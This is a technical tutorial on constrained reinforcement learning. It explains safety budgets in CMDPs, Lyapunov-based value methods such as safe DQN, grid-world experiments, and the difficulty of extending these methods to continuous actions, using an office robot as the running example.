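# Safe reinforcement learning with continuous actions: the limits of value-based methods and the move to policy gradients

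## Constrained reinforcement learning and its two families of methods

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent chooses an action, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. It gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward. Nothing in this scheme stops the agent from causing damage while pursuing reward. Safe reinforcement learning limits such behaviour, most often by assigning a second number, the safety cost, to undesirable states or actions and capping its expected total.

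For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross an office to a charging dock and should rarely bump into anything on the way. Ten times a second, its controller reads the sensors and sets the speeds of the two wheels. The state $s$ is the information the controller has at that moment (position, heading, distances to nearby obstacles), and the action $a$ is the pair of wheel speeds. The actions are discrete if the controller can choose only from a few commands, such as forward, left, right and stop, and continuous if it can set any speed within a range. The reward $r$ might be 1 on reaching the dock and 0 otherwise, and the safety cost $d$ is 1 for every step in which the robot touches something.

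Because wheels slip and people walk past, the same action $a$ in the same state $s$ can lead to different next states $s'$, with probabilities given by the distribution $P(s'|s,a)$. States, actions, rewards and $P$ together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot chooses actions according to its policy $\pi(a|s)$, which gives each action a probability in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state.

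### Returns and values

The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of rewards over a run with later rewards weighted less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights fall. In an example from Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at the goal counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent prefers the shorter path. The discount factor implies a rough horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At $\gamma=0.95$ that is about 20 steps, or two seconds for this robot.

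The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

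Q also satisfies a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The agent can therefore learn from single steps. It compares its old estimate, on the left, with the reward it just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state, then moves the old estimate part of the way toward that sum. For the best possible policy, the average over $a'$ becomes a maximum, $\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$.

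### Adding a safety budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a safety cost $d$ and a safety budget $d_0$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, d(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_0$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this form and allows several safety costs, each with its own limit. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) states the same problem with a task cost to minimise, which is the reward with its sign reversed. *SGPC* (2026), a method for learning from stored data, still starts from this formulation, with one action-value function for reward and another for safety cost. The safety-cost function, $Q_d^\pi(s,a)$, has the same definition and Bellman equation as $Q^\pi$, with $d$ in place of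 $r$. A learned estimate of $Q_d^\pi$ is called a safety critic.

Why not simply subtract the collisions from the reward? Because then someone has to decide in advance how much progress one collision is worth, and a wrong guess yields a reckless robot or one that never leaves its corner. Achiam and colleagues argue that for many applications it is more convenient to specify a reward and constraints separately. A budget is in units that people can discuss, such as collisions per trip. (One group of methods does put a price on safety cost but adjusts it during learning; that price is the Lagrange multiplier.)

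The budget limits an average over runs. If $d_0$ is 0.2 collisions per trip and we ignore discounting, a robot that brushes a chair leg on one trip in five meets the limit, and so does one that hits things 20 times on one trip and nothing on the other 99. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even an optimal solution of a CMDP can satisfy the constraint while individual trajectories violate safety. The same holds in a chemical plant, the setting of *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). A cost for exceeding a maximum temperature keeps overheating rare on average but does not rule it out on any particular occasion.

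An optimal policy may even use its whole budget to increase its return. Suppose the robot can take a quick route through a crowded hall, with an expected return of 0.9 and one expected collision, or a slow corridor, with a return of 0.6 and no collisions. If the budget is 0.2 expected collisions, always taking the hall exceeds it, and always taking the corridor earns 0.6. Taking the hall at random on one trip in five earns 0.66 and uses exactly the whole budget. So in a CMDP the best choice in a state can be a mix of actions, whereas an ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state.

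Discounting loosens the limit further. At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision 100 steps into the trip counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Chow and colleagues avoided this in their 2018 formulation by assuming that every run ends within a bounded time and summing costs without discounting.

Stricter limits exist. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations, of which four show the range:

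| Type of limit | Condition | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t d_t\big]\le d_0$ | Few collisions on average |
| Joint chance constraint | $\Pr[\text{any unsafe state in the run}]\le\xi$ | Few trips with any collision |
| Almost-sure total | $\Pr\big[\sum_t\gamma^t d_t\le d_0\big]=1$ | Every trip stays within the quota |
| Hard limit at each step | $\Pr[d_t\le\xi]=1$ for every $t$ | No contact at all, if $\xi=0$ |

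These formulations are related. Wachi and colleagues connect them by noting that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.2 therefore guarantees that at least 80% of trips are free of collisions. If the budget is zero, the limit on expected cost becomes a hard constraint, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise defines a hard constraint as one whose threshold equals the lowest possible cost. In an office full of people, however, there may be no policy that never collides, and then the problem has no solution.

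An intermediate option is to limit the cost of the worst runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes versions of the CMDP that replace the expected cost with a risk measure such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is roughly the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. Over the worst 1% of trips, the average cost is 1 for the robot that brushes a chair leg one time in five and 20 for the robot with the single disastrous trip.

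### Safety during training and safety afterwards

The definition so far concerns one policy, but learning produces a long series of them, and the robot has to drive around with each to gather data. Only the last policy matters when training in a simulator, but every collision is real if the robot trains in the office. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm that could damage itself, the plant or people nearby while learning to assemble a product.

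A method can produce a safe final policy but behave unsafely during training. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) argue that the adjustable-penalty (Lagrangian) approach converges to a safe policy but does not guarantee that the policies before it are safe. To measure the final policy's safety, one estimates $D(\pi)$ from test runs. For safety during training, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the cost rate, which is the sum of all safety costs during training divided by the number of steps taken. A robot that touched something in 5,000 of a million training steps has a cost rate of 0.005.

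Exploration can make an agent less safe during training than its evaluation suggests. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may never discover a better one, so learning algorithms add some randomness. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) added random noise to each action while gathering data and switched it off for evaluation. If a robot were trained this way, the noise could cause collisions that the evaluation would not record.

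### Why learning is necessary at all

If the states and actions are finite and $P$ is known, a CMDP can be solved exactly by linear programming, an approach that goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Expected return is then $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and expected safety cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x$, and so are the equations that make $x$ consistent with $P$. A standard linear program solver can therefore find the best $x$, and normalising $x$ within each state gives the policy.

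The office robot meets neither condition. Nobody can write down how its wheels slip or where people will walk, and its positions and speeds are real numbers, so $x(s,a)$ cannot be stored in a finite table. Chow and colleagues name these two obstacles, unknown models and large or continuous spaces, as a main reason CMDPs had not been very popular in reinforcement learning by 2018. The robot therefore has to learn from samples, using neural networks instead of tables.

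### Value-based methods

A value-based method learns $Q$ and lets the policy follow from it: in each state, take the action with the highest value. The classic example is Q-learning. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, it makes the correction

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=1$. In the first run the agent learns that moving forward from the last cell is worth 1. In the second, the cell before it gets $0.9\times1=0.9$, and in the third the first cell gets 0.81. The value of the goal spreads backwards one cell at a time.

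The correction uses the best next action even if the agent takes a different one. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn from data gathered by an earlier policy or another controller. An on-policy method learns only from data gathered by the current policy, so it needs new data each time the policy changes.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network for $Q$. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It computes the targets from an older copy of the network so that they do not shift at every update. DQN became famous for playing Atari games from the screen image, where the actions are a few joystick moves and a fire button.

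Tabular Q-learning converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. With function approximation this guarantee no longer holds, and learning from old data can make the estimates diverge. Q-learning also tends to overrate the action it picks, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often one that happens to be too high. Conversely, an agent that selects actions for their low estimated safety cost $Q_d$ will favour those whose danger it has underestimated.

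The greedy step is the search for the best action. With four actions, it compares four numbers. Under a safety budget, it searches for the best mix of actions that respects a safety limit. Chow and colleagues derived that limit in 2018 from a Lyapunov function, a bound on future safety cost that can be checked state by state. When actions are continuous, such as wheel speeds, they can't be listed and compared one by one, so greedy improvement needs "a global maximisation at every step" (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

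### Policy-gradient and actor-critic methods

Policy-gradient methods start from the policy itself. They write it as a function $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, typically a neural network. For the robot, the network might put out a mean and a spread for each wheel speed, from which the controller draws the actual speeds. Learning moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return:

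$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\pi,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the discounted distribution of states that the policy visits. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the change in parameters that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $Q$ weights it by how well the action turns out. In practice most methods use the advantage $A$ instead of $Q$, which leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. With $A$, speeds that did better than usual become more likely, and speeds that did worse become less likely. The formula only involves actions that the robot has sampled, so it works with a continuous range of speeds. Replacing $Q$ with $Q_d$ gives the direction in which expected safety cost rises.

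The simplest way to set the weight is to use the return of the run that followed, which is correct on average but varies so much between runs that learning is slow. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate $V$, $Q$ or $A$ with the help of the Bellman equation, and use it to guide the policy, the actor. They still use value functions, as value-based methods do, but they don't search over actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) counts them among the approaches best suited to control problems without a model of the dynamics.

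Four of these algorithms serve as building blocks for the safe methods:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from Lillicrap and colleagues, is off-policy. Its actor puts out a single action per state, and each update nudges that action in the direction in which the critic's $Q$ rises.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is on-policy. Each update seeks the largest estimated gain in return within a trust region, a cap on how far the new policy may differ on average from the old one.
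- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an on-policy relative of TRPO that is simpler to run. In the version that Chow and colleagues used in 2019, a penalty for moving away from the old policy replaces the cap.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and keeps its policy random, with a bonus for randomness on top of the reward.

DDPG shows most plainly what replaces the greedy step. With $\mu_\theta(s)$ for the actor's output, its update follows

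$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big]$$

The critic supplies the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action, which might show that $Q$ would rise with a little more speed on the left wheel and a little less on the right. The actor takes a small step in that direction without searching all possible wheel speeds for the best one. This takes little computation, but the step relies only on local information, so if $Q$ has several peaks, the actor may climb a lower one.

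For a robot that learns in a real office, the choice between on-policy and off-policy data is partly a matter of safety. An off-policy method can reuse each recorded collision many times, and may need fewer of them. With an on-policy method, the robot has to drive again after every update, but the collisions counted come from the policy that is about to be updated.

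## How value-based Lyapunov methods keep a policy within its safety budget

A safety budget caps a total over a whole run, but a value-based method chooses actions one state at a time. When the office robot reaches the doorway between the crowded hall and the quiet corridor, a limit of 0.2 collisions per trip does not by itself determine which way it may turn. In 2018, Chow and colleagues found a way to give every state its own limit, so that any policy that stays within all of these limits also stays within the budget.

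The idea comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function is a quantity, much like energy, that never rises as a system runs. Engineers use them to prove that a system settles down. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, date the first use in reinforcement learning to 2002, when Perkins and Barto trained an agent to switch between controllers designed with Lyapunov functions. Earlier researchers had to design the function by hand, but Chow and colleagues compute it from the safety cost of a policy that already meets the budget.

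### From one budget to a limit at every state

The construction starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$, whose expected total safety cost is within the budget $d_0$. For the robot, this could be the policy of always taking the corridor. Chow and colleagues charge safety cost by state, $d(s)$, and do not discount it. For any policy $\pi$ and any function $L$ of the state, they use the Bellman operator

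$$(T_\pi L)(s)=d(s)+\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,L(s')$$

This is the safety cost in state $s$ plus the average of $L$ over the next state. A function $L$ that is never negative, and is zero once the run has ended, is a Lyapunov function for the baseline if

$$(T_{\pi_B}L)(s)\le L(s)\;\text{ for every } s,\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(s_0)\le d_0$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. $L(s)$ works like an allowance for the safety cost still to come. Under the first condition, the allowance in each state covers the cost charged there plus the average allowance in the next state. Under the second, the allowance at the start is no larger than the budget. The baseline's own expected future safety cost meets both conditions, so at least one Lyapunov function always exists.

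Now take any other policy $\pi$ that meets the same local condition, $(T_\pi L)(s)\le L(s)$ in every state. Apply $T_\pi$ to both sides. The operator only averages and adds a fixed cost, so it preserves the inequality, and $T_\pi^2L\le T_\pi L\le L$. After $k$ applications,

$$L(s_0)\;\ge\;(T_\pi^k L)(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}d(s_t)+L(s_k)\Big]$$

Each application replaces the allowance for one more step with that step's expected safety cost. Once every run has ended, $L(s_k)$ is zero and only the expected total safety cost $D(\pi)$ remains, so $D(\pi)\le L(s_0)\le d_0$.

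The baseline guarantees that a suitable $L$ exists and that at least one policy satisfies all the local limits. This proof does not use the baseline, so the new policy can differ from it by any amount and still be safe.

### Sharing out the unused budget

If $L$ is simply the baseline's own expected future cost, the local limits are tight. The corridor robot has $L=0$ at the doorway, so it can never enter the hall, even though its budget of 0.2 collisions is untouched. Chow and colleagues make room by adding slack $\epsilon(s)\ge0$ to the cost of each state:

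$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(d(s_t)+\epsilon(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

At the starting state this equals the baseline's safety cost plus all the slack it expects to collect on the way, and the sum has to fit within $d_0$. The simplest choice is the same slack at every step:

$$\epsilon=\frac{d_0-D(\pi_B)}{\text{expected episode length}}$$

With a budget of 5, a current cost of 3 and an expected length of 100 steps, the slack is 0.02 per step. In a state with 40 steps left on average, $L$ is the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.8. In their discounted version of 2019, Chow and colleagues multiply the unused budget by $1-\gamma$ instead of dividing it by the episode length, which also gives 0.02 at $\gamma=0.99$.

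Constant slack is a simplification. The original proposal was to choose the slack with the largest sum over all states, on the reasoning that more slack admits more policies and so is more likely to admit the best one. The solution to this linear program puts the whole unused budget in the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visits that state 0.05 times per run, an unused budget of 2 becomes a slack of 40 there and zero everywhere else. If the baseline never visits some state, the sum has no finite maximum. The versions that learn from samples use constant slack, which Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) describe as a heuristic in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*.

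How the slack is spread makes a large difference to how fast a policy can improve. Suppose that the corridor route takes 100 steps, counting the one at the doorway, and that the hall takes 50 steps and brings one expected collision. If all the slack sits at the doorway, the allowance is 0.2 there, 1 in the hall and 0 in the corridor. The robot may then enter the hall with probability 0.2, which is the best possible policy. If the slack is spread evenly at 0.002 per step, the allowance at the doorway is still 0.2, but it is 0.198 at the start of the corridor and 1.1 at the start of the hall. A probability $p$ of entering the hall must now satisfy

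$$1.1\,p+0.198\,(1-p)\le0.2$$

so $p$ can be at most about 0.002. The corridor reserves almost all the spare allowance for steps on which the robot has no use for it. The next update starts from the slightly bolder policy and shares out what is left, but it takes about 60 updates to use half the budget. The policy stays safe all the while, and it improves slowly.

### The linear program at each state

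To state the local limit in terms of actions, define the Lyapunov action-value

$$Q_L(s,a)=d(s)+\epsilon(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,L(s')$$

The baseline's average of $Q_L$ in a state is exactly $L(s)$, and the condition $T_\pi L\le L$ becomes a limit on how far the new policy's average may exceed it. The greedy step is therefore the following problem, with the sign of the paper's task cost reversed to give a reward:

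$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\le\epsilon(s)$$

The unknowns are the probabilities of the actions in one state. The objective and the limit are both linear in these probabilities, so the algorithm solves a separate small linear program for each state.

Suppose that a state has three actions, that the baseline always takes the third, and that the slack is 2:

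| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return $Q$ | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Lyapunov action-value $Q_L$ | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseline probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best permitted probability | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |

The baseline's average $Q_L$ is 1, and the new policy's average may be at most 3. Always taking action 1 is too risky because its $Q_L$ is 8. Always taking action 2 is allowed and gives a value of 4, but its $Q_L$ is only 2, which leaves one unit of the limit unused. Taking action 1 with probability 1/6 and action 2 with probability 5/6 gives an average $Q_L$ of $8/6+10/6=3$ and a value of $10/6+20/6=5$. A method restricted to single actions would therefore get a fifth less than the attainable value in this state.

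A fixed penalty on risk also doesn't determine the mix. With a penalty of 1 per unit of $Q_L$, the scores are $10-8=2$, $4-2=2$ and $0-1=-1$. Actions 1 and 2 tie, so mixing them in a proportion of 1/6 scores no better than any other proportion. With a smaller penalty, action 1 alone scores highest, and with a larger one, action 1 scores lower than action 2.

Two actions are always enough in one of these programs, because there is only one limit besides the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. For the CMDP as a whole, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, cite a related proof by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and there between two actions. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012)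 shows that, when every run ends, it is also optimal to choose at random, once at the start, between two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. One drawback of the Lyapunov method is that it can mix actions in many states at once, because it replaces the single global limit with a separate limit in each state, and each of these may bind.

Chow and colleagues also give a shortcut that avoids a linear-programming solver. They add a small bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, and the solution becomes a formula:

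$$\pi(a|s)\propto\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_L(s,a)}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a price on risk that a one-dimensional search finds separately for each state. In the three-action example with $\tau=1$, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.17, 0.78 and 0.05 and a value of 4.85. As $\tau$ shrinks, the answer approaches the exact one. (A quadratic approximation of the same formula extends it to continuous actions.)

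### Planning with a known model

If the transition probabilities are available, this greedy step turns the two standard planning algorithms into safe ones. Safe policy iteration (SPI) repeats three steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected safety cost from every state, the slack that remains and the resulting $L$.
2. Compute the current policy's expected return, $Q$.
3. Solve the linear program in every state. The solutions together form the next policy, which becomes the new baseline.

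Safe value iteration (SVI) does not work out the full return of each policy. It improves a running estimate of $Q$, as Q-learning does, but in place of the highest value in the next state it uses the value of the best permitted mix:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{\pi\,\text{permitted at}\,s'}\;\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

It then recomputes the slack and $L$ for the policy that these choices define. In the three-action state, ordinary value iteration would pass back a value of 10, but safe value iteration passes back 5. The values of earlier states therefore exclude any return that the agent could obtain only by breaking the limit.

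### Learning from samples

Without a model, or with too many states to visit one by one, neural networks have to replace the exact calculations. Safe DQN (SDQN) trains three of them on steps from a replay buffer. One estimates the return $Q$, and another is a safety critic, $Q_d$. The third estimates $Q_T$, the number of steps until the run ends. With constant slack, the Lyapunov action-value is a simple combination of the last two:

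$$Q_L(s,a)=Q_d(s,a)+\epsilon\,Q_T(s,a)$$

The slack also comes from these networks. It is the difference between the budget and the estimated safety cost at the starting state, divided by the estimated length of the run. The linear program then needs only the network outputs and the baseline's action probabilities in the current state, with no transition probabilities.

The training target for the return is the reward plus the value of the mix that the linear program selects in the next state. The targets for safety cost and run length use the current baseline policy instead, because $L$ has to describe the future under that policy.

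The algorithm solves the linear program only for the states in a sampled batch, so the new policy is not yet defined for other states. Policy distillation extends it to them by training a separate policy network on the batch. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the solved action probabilities as the correct outputs. The training error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. After training, the network gives action probabilities in any state and can serve as the next baseline. In the three-action state, it would learn to output roughly 1/6, 5/6 and 0.

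Distillation also adds error. If the network output action probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 in that state, the average $Q_L$ would be 3.5 instead of the permitted 3. When the limit binds, the linear program's solution meets it exactly, so even small errors towards the riskier action push the policy over it.

Safe DPI (SDPI) is the learned counterpart of safe policy iteration. It trains the return network on the current policy's behaviour, then solves the same linear program and distils the result in the same way. To make learning more stable, it can also move only part of the way from the current policy $\pi_k$ to the solved policy $\pi'$, giving $(1-\alpha)\pi_k+\alpha\pi'$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

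### What is proved and what is not

Chow and colleagues prove two properties of safe policy iteration when all calculations are exact. First, if the current policy meets the budget, so does the next one. This follows from applying the Bellman operator repeatedly, as described above. Second, the expected return never falls in any state. Because the slack is not negative, the current policy always satisfies the constraints of its own linear program, so the solution is at least as good in every state. The policies also converge if a suitable smoothing term is added to both optimisation problems. For safe value iteration, they prove that every policy meets the budget and that the values converge, but not that each policy is better than the one before.

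Neither algorithm is sure to find the best policy within the budget. The local limits are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and the best policy may break one of them. Chow and colleagues do prove optimality on the condition that the baseline is close enough to the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They measure closeness by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities in a state. One part of the condition requires, in every state,

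$$D_{TV}(\pi^*,\pi_B)(s)\;\le\;\frac{d_0-D(\pi_B)}{2\,\bar T^2\,d_{\max}}$$

where $\bar T$ is the longest possible run and $d_{\max}$ the largest safety cost of a single step. With a budget of 5, a current cost of 3, runs of at most 100 steps and a largest cost of 1, the permitted distance is 0.0001. Two policies that always take different actions in a state have a distance of 1 there. So the baseline would have to be nearly identical to the optimal policy already. It is also hard to check the condition without knowing the optimal policy, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. One of the reviewers of Chow and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference called it "not verifiable computationally".

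In practice, they recompute $L$ from each improved policy, hoping that the baseline eventually comes close enough. They say this often works in experiments but do not claim that it is guaranteed to.

Another reviewer objected to the assumption that every run ends within a fixed number of steps, whatever the policy. Taken strictly, this rules out returning to a state the agent has already visited, which an agent on a grid can do. A time limit on each run would satisfy the assumption if the state included the elapsed time, but the agents in the experiments saw only their position or a picture of the map. The assumption is unnecessary with a discount factor below 1.

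The guarantees also weaken when neural networks estimate the costs. Suppose the budget is 5 and the safety critic estimates the current policy's cost as 3 when it is actually 4.5. The formula then allows 2 units of slack when only 0.5 remains, so the next policy's cost could be as high as 6.5. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of such guarantees under function approximation as an open problem for Lyapunov methods.

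An unsafe starting policy can also leave the linear program without a solution. If the policy has a cost of 7 against a budget of 5 over 100 steps, the slack is $-0.02$. The program then requires actions safer than the starting policy's, and it has no solution in a state without such actions. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, consider the need for a safe starting policy a serious limit on SDQN, because many real tasks don't have one.

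### Other ways to divide the budget

The Lyapunov allowance depends only on the agent's current state, so a robot that has hit five chairs gets the same allowance in a given state as one that has hit none.

Satija and colleagues learn a second safety critic that runs backwards in time and estimates the cost an agent has typically incurred by the time it reaches a state. Their local limit requires this past cost plus the expected future cost not to exceed $d_0$. This removes the need to calculate slack or compare against the optimal policy, but their safety proof requires each policy to be very close to the one before. For the numbers above, the permitted distance is again 0.0001 per state. The Lyapunov safety proof does not restrict the size of an update, which is an advantage in theory. Satija and colleagues also leave open how far their final policy may fall short of the best one.

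A more exact approach is to make the remaining budget part of the state. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, do this for problems in which the real environment may differ from the simulator and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. They prove that a policy based on the ordinary state alone can be suboptimal in such problems, because the best action may depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used. Their algorithm, like those of Chow and colleagues, solves a linear program with a single constraint in each state. They bound the number of samples it needs, but it requires a simulator that can restart from any state and action, and adding the budget to the state enlarges the state space.

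### Grid-world tests

Chow and colleagues tested the four algorithms on a simulated navigation task in which an agent crosses a 25 × 25 grid. At each step the agent moves to one of four neighbouring cells, but with probability 0.05 it moves to a random neighbour instead. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the destination gives a reward of 1,000, and each step onto an obstacle adds 1 to the safety cost. In the standard setting, obstacles fill 30% of the grid, the safety budget is 5 and a run lasts at most 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 trials.

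The first experiments gave the algorithms the true transition probabilities and varied the obstacle density from 0 to 0.5. All methods started from the policy with the lowest safety cost:

| Method | Within budget? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Yes, at all densities | Good throughout |
| Safe value iteration | Yes, at all densities | Near-optimal at low density, worse as obstacles increase |
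| Lagrangian method | Not at high densities | Near-optimal in most settings |
| Simpler conservative limits | Yes | Barely better than the starting policy |

One of the simpler limits is the budget divided by the maximum run length, applied at every step. With a budget of 5 and 200 steps, the expected cost of the next step may never exceed 0.025, so the agent can hardly ever cross an obstacle on purpose, even when one crossing would save a long detour and stay within the budget. A Lyapunov function, by contrast, can allow a high cost in one place if the baseline's future cost and the slack leave room for it.

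Altman's linear program over visit counts can also solve this task exactly. Chow and colleagues compared computing times on a larger grid of 60 × 60 cells. Each iteration of the Lyapunov algorithms took about 25 seconds, or some 7 milliseconds per cell. Safe policy iteration needed 60 iterations, which took about 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration needed around 200, which took about 5,000 seconds. The exact linear program took over 9,500 seconds, but it returned the optimal policy, which the faster methods are not guaranteed to do. One of the NeurIPS reviewers still found the algorithms very computationally demanding for a grid world. Each cell offered only four moves, and the linear programs grow with the number of actions.

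In the second set of experiments, the agents had to learn from experience, with safety budgets of 1 and 5. Some received their position as a code, and others received an image of the whole map. Chow and colleagues compared SDQN and SDPI with versions that had no safety limit and with Lagrangian versions, for which they chose the weight of the safety penalty by an extensive search. They started all agents from a random policy to make the task harder.

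SDQN and SDPI learned policies within the budget, in some cases with returns close to those of the unconstrained agents. Once either algorithm had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and broke the limit more during training, and their results depended heavily on their starting conditions. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier during learning gave similar or worse behaviour.

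These results support the main claim that a safe policy stays safe under the updates. Because of the random start, however, they provide little evidence about safety in the earliest episodes, which the theoretical guarantee does not cover.

Two later tests by other groups were less favourable. Satija and colleagues used a 12 × 12 grid with the same hazard density and movement noise, a budget of two hazard crossings, 20 random seeds and a random starting policy. Their own method kept to the budget better than the Lyapunov method but earned somewhat less reward. Jeddi and colleagues repeated the navigation task with budgets of 1 and 5 and found that SDQN became safe only towards the end of training. Their own method, which adds a memory and a separate predictor of violations, met the limit from the early episodes. Both groups were presenting a competing algorithm, so the comparisons may favour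 their own. But their results fit the theory, which guarantees safety only once the agent has a safe policy and accurate estimates of its cost.

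## Why these methods stall when actions are many or continuous

The agent in the grid-world tests had four moves, so each greedy step compared four estimates of return and four of risk. A robot that sets wheel speeds or motor torques chooses from a continuous range, so it can't compare every action this way. In 2019, Chow and colleagues wrote that applying their value-based algorithms to continuous actions "is not straightforward". In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (2020), Chow, Nachum and colleagues wrote that the algorithms "are restricted to discrete-action problems".

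When actions are continuous, the policy update becomes an optimisation over a continuous set, and both the return and the safety limit become integrals over that set. The problem is harder still because there are as many safety limits as states. Errors in the learned critics also grow with the number of actions to choose from. Switching to policy gradients removes only some of these difficulties.

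### The greedy step becomes a search

Q-learning must find the best action both when the agent acts and when it computes a training target (*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, 2025). Safe DQN must do the same.

Chow and colleagues trained on ten batches of 128 states after every 100-step episode in their grid-world experiments. This required 1,280 greedy steps per episode, and with continuous actions each step would require a separate search over actions.

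The search would be manageable if $Q$ had a single peak, because the algorithm could climb it. But if a chair stands directly in front of the office robot, turning left or right is good and driving straight on is bad, so $Q$ has two peaks with a valley between them. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, plotted $Q$ for a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot in which certain ranges of actions were unsafe, and found several peaks. Safety restrictions can therefore make the search harder by giving $Q$ more than one peak.

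Finding the best action can be hard even when actions have only one dimension, as in the pendulum task that *Zeroth-Order Supervised Policy Improvement* (2020) examines using TD3, a refinement of DDPG. The learned $Q$ was never a single-peaked function of the action, and TD3 missed the best action in many states.

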